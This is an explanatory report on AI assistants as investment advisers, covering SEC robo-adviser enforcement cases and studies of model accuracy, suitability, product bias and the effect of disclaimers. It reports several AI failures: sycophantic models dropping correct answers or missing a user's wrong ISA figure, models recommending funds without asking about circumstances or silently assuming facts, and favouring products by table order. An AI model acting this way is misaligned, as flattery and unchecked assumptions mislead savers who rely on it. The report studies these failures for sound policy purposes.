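Betterment found each coding error only after someone outside the firm asked a question, and one error had lasted nearly three years. The SEC attributed part of the problem to Betterment's lack of an adequate procedure for making sure that the engineers who changed the algorithms talked to the compliance staff who reviewed what clients read. The same communication failure could easily occur at an AI company that replaces its models every few months without updating its help pages.

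Betterment also added a clause to its contract in July 2018 disclaiming liability for losses from a failure to harvest. It had told existing clients in their contracts to check the website for changes, and it did not notify them of this one. The SEC objected to the lack of notice but did not rule on whether the clause was lawful.

### Boasts about returns and AI

Hedgeable, a small firm, published a comparison claiming that its clients earned 4.2% a year in 2014 and 2015, while clients of two rivals lost about half a percent a year. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) found that Hedgeable based its own figure on 22 accounts in one year and 38 in the other, and left out 1,104. It estimated its rivals' returns from their sign-up pages. It also presented two-year totals as annual rates, so the clients it selected had actually earned about 2.07% a year.

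Later cases followed the same pattern. The SEC fined Emperor Investments $25,000 in 2021 for misleading performance claims and its use of paid bloggers (InvestmentNews' *SEC fines robo-adviser Emperor Investments for false disclosures* (2021)). Another technology-based adviser advertised a 2,700% return based on three weeks of results from a hypothetical account, and its client agreements contained improper hedge clauses (FindKnowDo's *Investment Adviser Fined for Misleading Ads Based on Hypothetical Performance*).

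By 2024 firms were exaggerating their use of AI. Delphia, based in Toronto, said it used client data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed. According to SEC (2024), it collected some data but had no such AI. Delphia admitted to examiners in 2021 that it had not built the algorithm, and it corrected some of its statements, but it made similar claims again in a 2022 press release (O'Melveny's *SEC Targets "AI Washing" in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*).

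Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Its product looked the most like ChatGPT of any in these cases, since an online chatbot gave clients recommendations on how to divide their money. But conventional algorithms produced the recommendations, and the chatbot only passed them on (Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters*). The firm also falsely claimed to offer tax-loss harvesting, and its contract contained a hedge clause that the SEC considered impermissible. The SEC announced no finding about whether the chatbot's recommendations suited the clients who received them.

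### Did any firm pay for giving unsuitable advice?

The SEC did not find in any of the eight cases that a robo-adviser had recommended a portfolio that was wrong for a client's age, debts or ability to bear loss. The SoFi case came closest, because SoFi ignored its clients' taxes. Schwab put clients in portfolios that its own analysis showed were worse for them, but the SEC charged it over what it had told them about the cash. The Ally case was also about disclosure, as were all but one of the fiduciary-breach cases the SEC has brought under Atkins, according to Stradley Ronon.

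The 2021 examinations did find robo-advisers that had not always given suitable advice, but the SEC dealt with many of those problems through deficiency letters. False statements are also easier to prove than unsuitable advice. An investigator can compare a sentence on a website with what the software did, and the result is the same for every client. To prove unsuitability, the investigator has to establish what the firm knew about each client and what a reasonable adviser would have recommended. And a robo-adviser that sells only diversified, low-cost funds is unlikely to make a very bad recommendation.

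The precedents are therefore most helpful on honesty. If OpenAI were an adviser, the precedents would give it good reason to check that its description of ChatGPT matched the current model's behaviour, and to disclose any commercial interest that affected which funds ChatGPT named. US consumer protection law forbids almost any business from deceiving its customers, so a false claim that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers could be unlawful even if OpenAI is not an adviser. General consumer law less clearly requires a company to disclose a conflict that nobody has asked about, and even less clearly requires it to find out whether a fund suits the customer.

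The cases also do not cover the main failure in the $80,000 example, which was that ChatGPT named a fund without asking the woman anything. A typical robo-adviser could not have done that, because its software does not recommend a portfolio until the client has completed the questionnaire. The SEC has, however, had reason to criticise firms for asking too few questions.

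## How suitable are the answers that assistants give?

Unlike a robo-adviser, a general-purpose assistant will answer almost any question straight away, and its answer can go wrong in four ways:

- It states a false fact, such as an out-of-date tax limit.
- It recommends something before finding out what it needs to know.
- It has the user's details but recommends something that does not fit them.
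- It favours particular products or firms for reasons that have nothing to do with the user.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. A model that gets every tax rule right can still recommend a share fund to someone who needs the money next spring. Researchers looked for all four problems in 2026, mostly by prompting the models directly rather than through apps such as ChatGPT, so app users may see somewhat different answers. None of the tests involved an advertiser.

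### Wrong facts

The newest models seldom get a fact wrong when the question is precise. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current models in October 2026 on the returns of ten Indian mutual funds. When the question specified which version of the fund the investor held and how she had paid in, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were right every time, and most of the others were right 75% to 99% of the time.

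Older models had more trouble with rules that had changed. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, was trained on text written before India changed its capital gains tax in July 2024. It kept applying the old rule, which would understate the tax by about 10% in the researchers' test case. When they put the current rule in the prompt, the model answered correctly in all five runs.

Assistants seem to answer questions about debt less well than questions about investing. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (May 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were often close to perfect on diversification and retirement planning. On managing debts and mortgages, Claude scored 84%, Gemini 68% and GPT-5.4 53%. These debt scores seem to be based on about 19 questions, so a different set could easily change the ranking. The companies behind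 all three models have since released newer ones.

The best-known factual error comes from a test in September 2025, when the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*. One question was "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" Which? deliberately used the wrong figure. Savers in Britain can pay up to £20,000 a year into ISAs, accounts that shelter returns from tax. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules by paying in too much. ChatGPT scored 64% overall and Copilot 68%, as TechRound reported, but those scores also cover subjects such as travel and consumer rights. OpenAI has since replaced the models that ChatGPT used then.

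ChatGPT did better in another test, described in Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* Asked where to put £25,000, it suggested paying £20,000 into a cash ISA and the rest into an ordinary savings account, although it also quoted an outdated interest rate. Unlike the question in the earlier test, this one contained no mistake. The two tests may have used different versions of ChatGPT, but the contrast suggests that the ISA error was partly a failure to contradict the user.

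*The Price of Agreement* (April 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, in financial tasks that required models to look up evidence. When users disputed correct answers, models abandoned some of them, but the loss of accuracy was low to modest. An assistant may therefore correct a saver who is wrong about a rule, but the saver can't rely on it to do so.

### Answering without asking

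Yadav and colleagues also gave models data with unclear labels, to test whether they would check what a figure meant before using it. In one case, the user wanted the net inflow into share funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The only available record, labelled "growth", gave the change in the funds' total value. GPT-4.1 reported that figure as the net inflow, overstating the inflow almost threefold. GPT-4.1 and two other models asked the user a question in only 1 of 162 answers. In a follow-up that reused the same 14 questions in three wordings, GPT-6.1 Sol usually pointed out the gap in the data or asked the user about it. It was wrong in 38 of its 126 answers, while four other models were each wrong in about 100 of theirs.

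Another of their tests comes closer to personal advice. An investor asked how much she would receive, or owe in tax, if she sold a fund. The answer depended on something she had not mentioned, such as whether she lived in India, but the model could look it up in her profile. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up without being told to and were correct in all 20 runs. The researchers also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they picked because it had failed earlier tests. When they deleted the investor's country of residence from her profile, it assumed in all 20 runs that she lived in India and never mentioned the assumption.

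So current models are good at finding facts already on file, which should help users who link their bank accounts to ChatGPT. The models still have to ask about anything the records leave out, such as when the woman with $80,000 plans to retire.

AI models have difficulty asking users what they mean and then using the reply. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, September 2026) tested models on 173 questions about company accounts that each had two defensible answers. For example, Meta's operating income in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its apps division. Models could ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions before answering. They were right more than 90% of the time when told which meaning the user intended, but when they had to find out for themselves, the best score was 28.9%, or 44% in a smaller pilot. They often asked about the right ambiguity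 and still gave the wrong figure. Savers can explain themselves more fully than the simulated user could, so assistants would probably do better with a real person than they did in this test.

A separate problem is that ordinary people tell an assistant little about their finances. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking advice on spending and investing, and sent the usable ones to GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's latest model at the time. People described their finances in 43 words on average, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

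GPT-5.2 made up for some of this with general cautions. The March version of the paper by Choukhmane and colleagues reports that 83% of its replies discussed keeping money within easy reach, usually in an emergency fund, though only 6% of people had raised the subject. In one example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 asked how to start investing, without mentioning debts. The reply recommended paying off expensive debt, especially credit cards, before investing. The same advice would have helped the woman with $80,000, and ChatGPT could have given it without asking her anything. However, she could not learn from a general caution how much to hold in shares, because that depends on facts only she can supply.

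When users leave those facts out, the answer may depend on which assistant they use. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (March 2026) found that each model had its own default risk profile. GPT's was moderately aggressive and varied the most, Gemini's was moderately risky and very consistent, and Llama's was more cautious.

None of these studies counted how often a current assistant asks about a saver's age, debts and plans before it names a fund, though that number would be the most useful one for a regulator.

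### Knowing the facts and giving the wrong weight to them

Most tests of suitability give the model a complete profile, so it doesn't have to ask for details. The most recent is *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers used a survey that asked American households in 2007, and again in 2009, how much financial risk they were willing to take. In 2009, 41% gave a different answer. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They described each household to each model twice, once with the 2007 answer about risk and once with the 2009 answer, and kept all other details the same.

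The recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points among households whose answer had changed. Sending an identical prompt twice moved it by no more than about 4 points. Some people had good reason to change their answer after the crash of 2008, but the researchers found swings of a similar size using a European survey whose two rounds were six months apart, with no crisis between them. They object that the result depends so much on one survey question, which many people answer differently on another day, though they do not claim to know the right allocation for anyone.

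Clients' stated willingness to take risk influences the recommendations most when it is low. When clients rated it at 0 out of 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any of 100 clients, whatever their age. Age did make a difference among clients who answered 10. The models recommended about 85% in shares to those under 40 and 55% to those aged 60 or more.

Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made their advice steadier, but it also raised the recommended allocation to shares from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all risk. Asking the client about the answer worked much better. In a scripted test, the adviser asked about an answer that differed from the client's previous one, and the client said it was a mistake. This cut the unwanted swing from 33.5 points to 1.9, though real clients would answer less clearly than the scripted one.

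Earlier tests found the same heavy reliance on stated risk tolerance. In April 2026, Ross and Lo gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investments, then used statistics to work out which details predicted each recommendation (*One Size Fits None*, 2026). Across most models, risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, spread the weight more evenly. Web search improved diversification but made the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios more alike across clients. Ross and Lo argue that these results show a fault even if nobody knows the correct portfolio, because the law requires an adviser to consider the client's circumstances as a whole.

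In June 2026, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 investor profiles, five times each, asking them to choose among portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. Each model gave the same recommendation all five times for 83% to 92% of profiles, but all three models agreed on only 72.9%. For a 45-year-old with a moderate attitude to risk, a high income and 30 years to invest, the estimated chance that a model would recommend the riskiest portfolio was 4% for GPT, 17% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. The researchers chose this case because it was a close call, so the models would disagree less about most clients.

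A user's sex also affected some answers, though not always in the same direction. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended more shares when a prompt included "I am a man" than when it included the equivalent for a woman. Claude Opus 4.7 gave women slightly riskier portfolios than men with identical profiles, and GPT-5.5 showed no detectable difference.

The more favourable studies judged whether recommendations changed in the right direction from one client to another. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, a 2025 working paper by Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and concluded that the advice was generally suitable. This is compatible with the criticism, because a model that gives bold clients more shares than cautious ones will look suitable on average, even if its advice takes too little account of a particular client's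 income or debts. There has also been progress. In 2023, *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, by Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, found that how long someone planned to invest had little effect on GPT-4's recommendations. In the June 2026 study, it was one of the two strongest influences on all three models.

### Favourite funds

A model can favour a firm even if nobody has paid for it, because the text it learned from mentions that firm often. In the March version of their paper, Choukhmane and colleagues reported that fewer than 3% of people named a specific investment product in their prompts. GPT-5.2 named Vanguard products in 6% of its replies, iShares products in 2.9% and Schwab products in 1.3%. This preference is mild and may be harmless, since Vanguard is known for low fees. Most of the money GPT-5.2 put into risky investments went into diversified share funds.

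Older models' recommendations were more biased towards particular investments. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that recommendations were concentrated on certain products, most of all when the user wanted individual shares. GPT-3.5-Turbo, already old at the time, was the most biased. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 favoured investments from the user's home country, as many human investors do.

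The order in which a model receives data can also affect its answer. Indian mutual funds come in two versions that hold the same investments, but one costs more because it includes a distributor's commission. When Yadav and colleagues showed models a table with both versions, the one in the first column came first in 130 of 145 answers that listed both. Swapping the columns changed which version came first in 61 of 84 pairs. The researchers did not test whether readers act on the first figure they see. If readers do, a company could promote a product by sorting its tables, without instructing the model to favour it.

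### Which facts change the answer to the $80,000 question?

Suppose ChatGPT tells the woman with $80,000 to buy a technology fund. The fund could suit part of a young investor's savings, but she retires in four years. If it fell by 35% shortly before then, she would lose $28,000 and have $52,000 left to live on. Her card debt would also cost her about $1,320 a year in interest, or $5,280 by the time she retires, and she would still owe the $6,000.

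A few more facts would each change what a careful adviser told her:

| What she adds | How the advice changes |
|---|---|
| She owes $6,000 on a card at 22% | She should pay it off before investing |
| The card charges no interest until next year | She can wait, but should keep $6,000 in cash to clear it on time |
| She retires in four years and will live on this money | She should hold fewer shares and avoid a fund that depends on one industry |
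| A pension already covers her spending | She can afford a larger loss, if she can put up with one |
| She has no other savings | She should keep several months' spending in cash |
| Her employer matches retirement contributions | She should contribute enough to get the full match |
| She already owns a lot of technology shares | A technology fund would add to a risk she already has |

Her attitude to risk matters too, but it shows only whether she is willing to lose money, while most of the facts in the table concern whether she can afford to. Among people over 60, Bakshi and colleagues found that moving one step on the four-step risk question changed the proportion the models recommended holding in shares by roughly 25 percentage points. For her, that would mean about $20,000 more or less in shares, and a 35% fall in share prices would change her loss by about $7,000.

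### Are human advisers better?

Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy compared 190 professional advisers with nine models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The advisers and models all assessed the same ten fictional clients and chose among seven portfolios. Most of the models were more cautious than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. On the researchers' assumptions, £100,000 would grow over 20 years to about £230,700 under the advisers' average recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious model's. The *Journal of Corporate Finance* published the study in July, and King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) summarises it.

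However, human advisers typically charge 1% a year. After that fee, the human figure fell to about £190,300, almost the same as the worst AI result. Not every model was so cautious. One version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the humans' overall pattern, and some newer models recommended more risk than the humans did.

These figures are weak evidence of suitability for an ordinary saver. A portfolio with more shares will nearly always come out ahead in a 20-year projection, but the woman with $80,000 has only four years. The human advisers were also unusual. According to an earlier draft, *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), they worked in private banking in Western Europe, and more than a third of their clients had over $30 million. The advisers took the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the models they were compared with existed.

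The human advisers had their own bias, projecting their personal tastes onto clients. Those who held more shares tended to have real clients who held more, and were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, also found that professionals' recommendations broadly followed portfolio theory but reflected the advisers' own characteristics and investments. Models have no portfolios of their own, and in the King's study they showed this bias only when the prompt included an adviser's personal details.

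Commissions and fees can distort human advice further. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* cites an audit in which human advisers encouraged clients to buy expensive, actively managed funds when cheaper index funds were available. Assistants usually recommend the cheaper index funds.

People may also be more honest with a machine. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes research in which participants rated human advisers as more competent than AI. But the fear of being judged can stop people from admitting an embarrassing mistake to a human expert. A 61-year-old might not mention a credit card balance at 22% interest, for example, and without that information the expert's advice is less useful.

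Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to which advice is better. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and Sanz-Cruzado, April 2025) reports a laboratory study with 64 people. The AI advisers often matched human advisers at drawing out what people wanted, but struggled when someone's wishes conflicted. Participants mostly did not distinguish good advice from bad, and they trusted an adviser with an extroverted manner more even though it gave worse advice. The models in the study are well out of date, but there is no reason to think that users have become better judges since.

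### What if the alternative is no advice?

Most people who ask an assistant about investing would not otherwise consult a professional. Only about 9% of British consumers take regulated advice, and Baeckström and Matkovskyy cite a survey figure of 27% for American adults. Cost is one reason. An adviser who charged the woman 1% a year would take $800 of her $80,000 in the first year, and many advisers do not accept accounts that small.

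Choukhmane and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's advice with what people do now. They simulated the lives of people who followed the advice every year from the age of 22, with realistic jobs, pay and market returns. Many of the real people in their survey had saved very little at any age. In the simulation, nearly everyone had more than $10,000 by the age of 30, invested in diversified share funds, and gradually reduced their proportion of shares after 45. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

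GPT-5.2 gave flawed advice. It relied on round-number rules, did not rebalance portfolios after markets moved, and had people cut their spending too sharply when they lost a job, even if they had savings to draw on. The simulation also has important limitations, since its people cannot borrow, and so have no credit card debt, and they all do exactly what the model recommends.

Real investors might not follow the advice they get. *ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) tested AI advisers on simulated investors who could panic, lose trust or ignore what they heard. It modelled these investors on the behaviour of 7,199 real users and ran them through five years of Chinese fund prices. Advisers that gave more accurate and personal answers did not produce proportionally better results. But the investors were language models, so this is weaker evidence than a trial with people.

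If the woman with $80,000 would otherwise leave her money in the bank and keep paying 22% on her card, a reply like the one GPT-5.2 gave the 22-year-old would save her $1,320 a year at no cost. But a reply that only named a technology fund could leave her $28,000 worse off than if she had never asked. A rule that made providers refuse all questions about investing would prevent both replies, and most of the people who lost the good one would have no adviser to ask instead.

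## Do disclaimers change what people believe and do?

Instead of refusing investment questions, an assistant can answer them with a disclaimer that warns users not to rely too much on the answer. The disclaimer protects the woman with $80,000 only if she notices it, understands that nobody has checked whether the fund suits her, and believes this about the reply in front of her, however confident it sounds. She then has to act differently, perhaps by mentioning her retirement date or by asking someone else before she buys.

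If 80% of the users who reached each stage got through it, only about 41% would get through all four. These figures are invented, but researchers have studied each stage, mostly with warnings about investment funds. They found that most people notice the warning, and that it usually fails at a later stage.

### Do assistants still add disclaimers?

The best counts of AI disclaimers come from medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 health questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor, because those do not mention the model's own limits. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model they tested, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers, while the 2025 models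 averaged 0.97%.

Newer models usually suggest seeing a professional. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Software counted that suggestion in about 85% of answers, while human checkers, who were stricter, found it in 74% of a sample. Only 11% of answers included a statement that the model was not qualified. When people described their own symptoms, GPT-5.6 Sol never included one, Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 1% of answers, Claude Fable 5 in 2% and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus in 91%. The researchers found no clear trend from older to newer models, so the decline that Sharma and colleagues measured may not have continued everywhere.

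Advising a user to see a financial adviser at least gives her something to do, which the statement "I am not a financial adviser" does not. If assistants treat money questions as they treat health questions, most now give the referral and omit the statement. But there seems to be no comparable count for investment questions, and both medical studies tested models through developer interfaces. People who use the apps may also see a fixed warning near the chat box.

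Developers have some reason to put disclaimers back. On one of its measures, *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for answers to people's questions, gives no credit to personalised, high-stakes guidance, such as financial advice to people in difficulties like debt, if it has neither a disclaimer nor a referral. A general explanation of what a mortgage is can get full credit without a disclaimer, which is a sensible distinction. The benchmark also calls for disclaimers to be prominent and specific. But it scores only the reply, not what readers do with it, so a model could score well even if every user ignored its disclaimer.

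### People read the warning and buy anyway

The SEC requires American mutual fund advertisements that cite past returns to carry a warning that past performance does not guarantee future results. It does so because investors tend to buy funds that have recently done well, even though those funds seldom stay ahead. Researchers have tested this warning for years, so it is the best available guide to how a standard financial disclaimer works.

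In *Worthless Warnings?*, Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) showed advertisements for funds with high past returns to students (FA Magazine, 2010). Some advertisements had no disclaimer, and others displayed the SEC's warning more or less prominently (CBS News, *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*). The researchers asked the students how likely they were to invest and what returns they expected. The warning affected neither answer, and the researchers called it "completely ineffective".

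A later study helps to explain why. In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) asked 167 people to choose between two invented funds with the same average return, one of which had risen steadily. Of the people whose advertisements carried the warning, 81% later picked it out of a list of statements, compared with 7% of the others. But the warning made no difference to which fund they preferred. When asked what the warning meant, people mostly agreed that past performance was a "helpful but uncertain" guide (7.0 out of 9) and tended to disagree that it was irrelevant (4.3).

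These people noticed the warning and understood its words, but took it to mean something milder than the SEC intended. Someone could easily read "this is not financial advice" the same way, as a company's legal precaution, and still treat the recommendation above it as a useful tip.

Australia's regulator, ASIC, reported in *Financial advice: Mind the gap* (2019) that only 53% of the people it surveyed could correctly identify general advice, which doesn't take the customer's circumstances into account. After seeing the official general advice warning, nearly 40% still thought the adviser had to consider their personal circumstances. A user who believed that about ChatGPT might not mention her debts, because she would expect it to ask if they mattered.

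People can also find a warning informative without using it. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes an experiment in which participants valued a drinks company, read a press release and then valued the company again. Half the press releases included a caution about their forecasts. Participants who saw the caution considered it informative, but their valuations fell by about as much as those of participants who did not see it.

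The largest of these studies, *Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021), recruited 1,600 Americans and had each choose between two funds 60 times. The funds invested in much the same way, but one charged higher fees, so the cheaper fund was the better choice on average. Participants earned a bonus that depended on their funds' returns. The warning was almost impossible to miss, because participants clicked a button to confirm that they had read it, and it then stayed on the screen.

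One group saw the standard warning about past performance. In two of the three experiments, another group saw a message saying that some investors rely on past returns, but that "funds with low fees have the highest future results". The table shows how often people chose the cheaper fund.

| Participants and type of fund | No warning | Standard warning | Message about fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had invested in shares before; index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
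| Had invested in shares before; actively managed funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| Had never invested in shares; index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The two index funds charged 0.1% and 0.7% a year, a difference of $480 a year on $80,000. The standard warning did not help any of the three groups overall, and it made people with low financial literacy choose the cheaper fund less often. The message about fees helped both groups that saw it and helped the novices most.

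### Why some wording works

The message about fees gave people a fact they could use, instead of past returns, to make the choice. The standard warning told them only that past returns were not a guarantee, which most of them already knew.

Other researchers also found that more definite warnings worked better. Mercer and colleagues tested a warning that funds that have beaten their peers generally do not do so in future. It worked much better than the SEC's version, though some students still wanted the advertised funds. Johnson and colleagues told participants that "scientific research has shown that mutual funds cannot perform any better than luck", and that past performance was therefore irrelevant. In a test with 120 people, this reduced their stated likelihood of buying from 6.6 to 5.7 on a nine-point scale. The SEC had proposed a milder change, adding that future performance may be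 higher or lower, but this had no significant effect.

Even the strong warning changed people's opinions more than their investment choices. In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues gave 70 people an imaginary $1,000 to divide between a fund with a long record of gains and one with a short record. People who saw the strong warning agreed much more strongly that past performance was irrelevant, with an average rating of 5.7 out of 9, compared with 3.0 for those who saw the SEC's wording. They put an average of $541 into the fund with the longer record, compared with $604 for the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

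Kesten Green and a colleague reviewed 18 experiments relevant to compulsory disclaimers in advertising. The disclaimers increased confusion in all 18, and were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that looked at perceptions, attitudes or decisions. The review is a good reason not to assume that more information must help. But some compulsory messages may still work, given how much the message about fees improved novices' choices.

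It would be hard to write an equally good sentence for an AI assistant. In the experiment by Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, the same advice was right for everybody because one fund was always cheaper and otherwise equivalent. A share fund can be right for a saver of 30 and wrong for a woman of 61, so no fixed sentence can tell both of them what to do. A useful warning would have to state what the assistant doesn't know: "I don't know when you will need this money, and this fund could lose a third of its value just before then." An assistant that can write this warning could also ask her when she will need the money.

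Palmiter and Taha (2012), in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*, wanted the SEC at least to require a stronger warning, and to consider banning advertisements that show past performance. Taha told FA Magazine that if a good disclosure is one that makes people disregard the data, "Why should it be permitted in the first place?" The same question applies when an assistant names a fund and then tells the user not to rely on it. An assistant can also give general information without naming a fund, which leaves much less for the disclaimer to undo.

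### When an adviser admits to a conflict of interest

A conflict disclosure should help a client more than a general disclaimer, because she learns which way the advice may be biased. But she doesn't learn how large the bias is, and the disclosure can change how the adviser behaves.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that advisers gave more biased advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance and a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know how they were paid, and about $24 if the guesser did.

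After a disclosure, the guessers allowed more for bias, but not enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration. Their guesses rose by more than a dollar on average, and they earned less than guessers who knew nothing about the conflict. The researchers suggested that an adviser may exaggerate to make up for the client discounting his advice, and that he may also feel freer to exaggerate once he has given fair warning.

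Disclosure can put pressure on the client too. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had people choose between two gambles after an adviser recommended the worse one, which would benefit the adviser. People who knew about the adviser's interest trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. Some felt obliged to help the adviser once they knew what he stood to gain. After disclosure, refusing can also feel like accusing the adviser of bias.

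The researchers also found that this pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when the adviser did not know that the client had seen it, when the client could decide in private, and when she could change her mind later.

These findings raise doubts about the SEC's view that a client can consent to a conflict of interest just by staying with the adviser after reading the disclosure. She might stay partly because leaving would be awkward.

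The pressure to comply is probably weaker with an AI assistant. Most people would worry less about insulting ChatGPT than a person across a desk, and they can usually close the app and decide alone. The effect on advisers is harder to apply to AI. A model doesn't collect a commission, but the company that trains it might. Once that company has disclosed its referral fees, its staff may find it easier to approve a recommendation that earns one. This is speculation, since the experiments tested individual advisers, not software companies.

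Disclosure helps most when the adviser can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers accept or reject an incentive to give biased advice. When advisers had to disclose the incentive, or could choose to disclose whether they had one, more of them rejected it, so their clients received better advice. Sah later found that disclosure could also make advice less biased where professional norms strongly favored putting the client first. Requiring AI companies to disclose referral fees could therefore do some good even if no user read the disclosures, as long as some companies gave up the fees to avoid disclosing them.

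ASIC and its Dutch counterpart, the AFM, reviewed the wider evidence in *Disclosure: Why it shouldn't be the default* (2019). They concluded that disclosures and warnings often do less than regulators expect, sometimes backfire, and should not be the main form of consumer protection. Earlier research on "Borrowing money costs money", a warning in Dutch loan advertisements, had found no effect on behaviour.

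### Do warnings reduce reliance on AI answers?

Disclaimers had some benefit in the most careful experiment on AI. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions and to count the beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that half of it was good and half was bad. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

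On the logic questions, this group followed more of the good advice and less of the bad than the group that saw no warning. None of the other methods did as well, including one that highlighted the model's low-confidence words. However, this group's final answers were not significantly more accurate than the no-warning group's.

The reminder was less useful on the jars. It made people move less towards the model's number but did not significantly improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. A financial disclaimer with this effect could help a user by leading them to ignore a bad recommendation to buy a technology fund, but it could also harm them by leading them to ignore good advice to pay off a high-interest credit card.

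The logic questions were in one way an easy setting for a disclaimer, because participants had already worked out their own answers and could compare them with the model's. Many savers ask an assistant because they have no answer of their own. The participants also saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues thought the reminder might lose its effect as people got used to it. They suggested showing such warnings only when errors are especially likely.

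In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested almost exactly the sentence that assistants use: "This is general information, not financial advice." The study was small, with 52 mostly well-educated people rating short passages on finance, health and AI. Putting the disclaimer before the passage, after it in ordinary type or after it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Some took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the text more.

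Todkar's results also show why researchers shouldn't rely on what people say about disclaimers. Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.1 out of 5, close to the 3.4 among those who saw it in bold, so people evidently cannot report very well what influenced them. The study is too small and indirect to settle how the disclaimer affects investors, and nobody seems to have run a large trial measuring what people do with their money after an assistant adds it.

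### What do British users think protects them?

The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people in Britain aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some in the next year. Forty-four per cent wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. If AI advice went wrong, 32 per cent expected compensation through the Financial Ombudsman Service or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers when an authorised firm fails.

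Of them, 73% knew that AI could give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check the sources it cited. Yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI's answers. If all these percentages refer to the same 666 people, at least 24% thought this even though they understood that they should check the sources. Some may have thought that checking the AI's own sources was enough, but these people would have learned nothing new from a disclaimer that they should check important information.

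An earlier and larger survey asked a more precise question about legal protection. For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts in April 2026. It asked what they could do if something went wrong after they used a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT for advice about investment options. The answer options included two formal routes, a complaint that the firm had to consider fairly and an appeal to the ombudsman. Forty per cent correctly chose neither, 21% chose at least one, and 39% did not know.

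People who already used AI for personal finance were no better informed, with 39% giving the correct answer. But they were more often wrong than unsure, as 41% chose at least one route that did not exist and 20% said they did not know. Among regular users, 39% of those who trusted AI to admit ignorance and not to mislead them thought they could complain, compared with 18% of the others.

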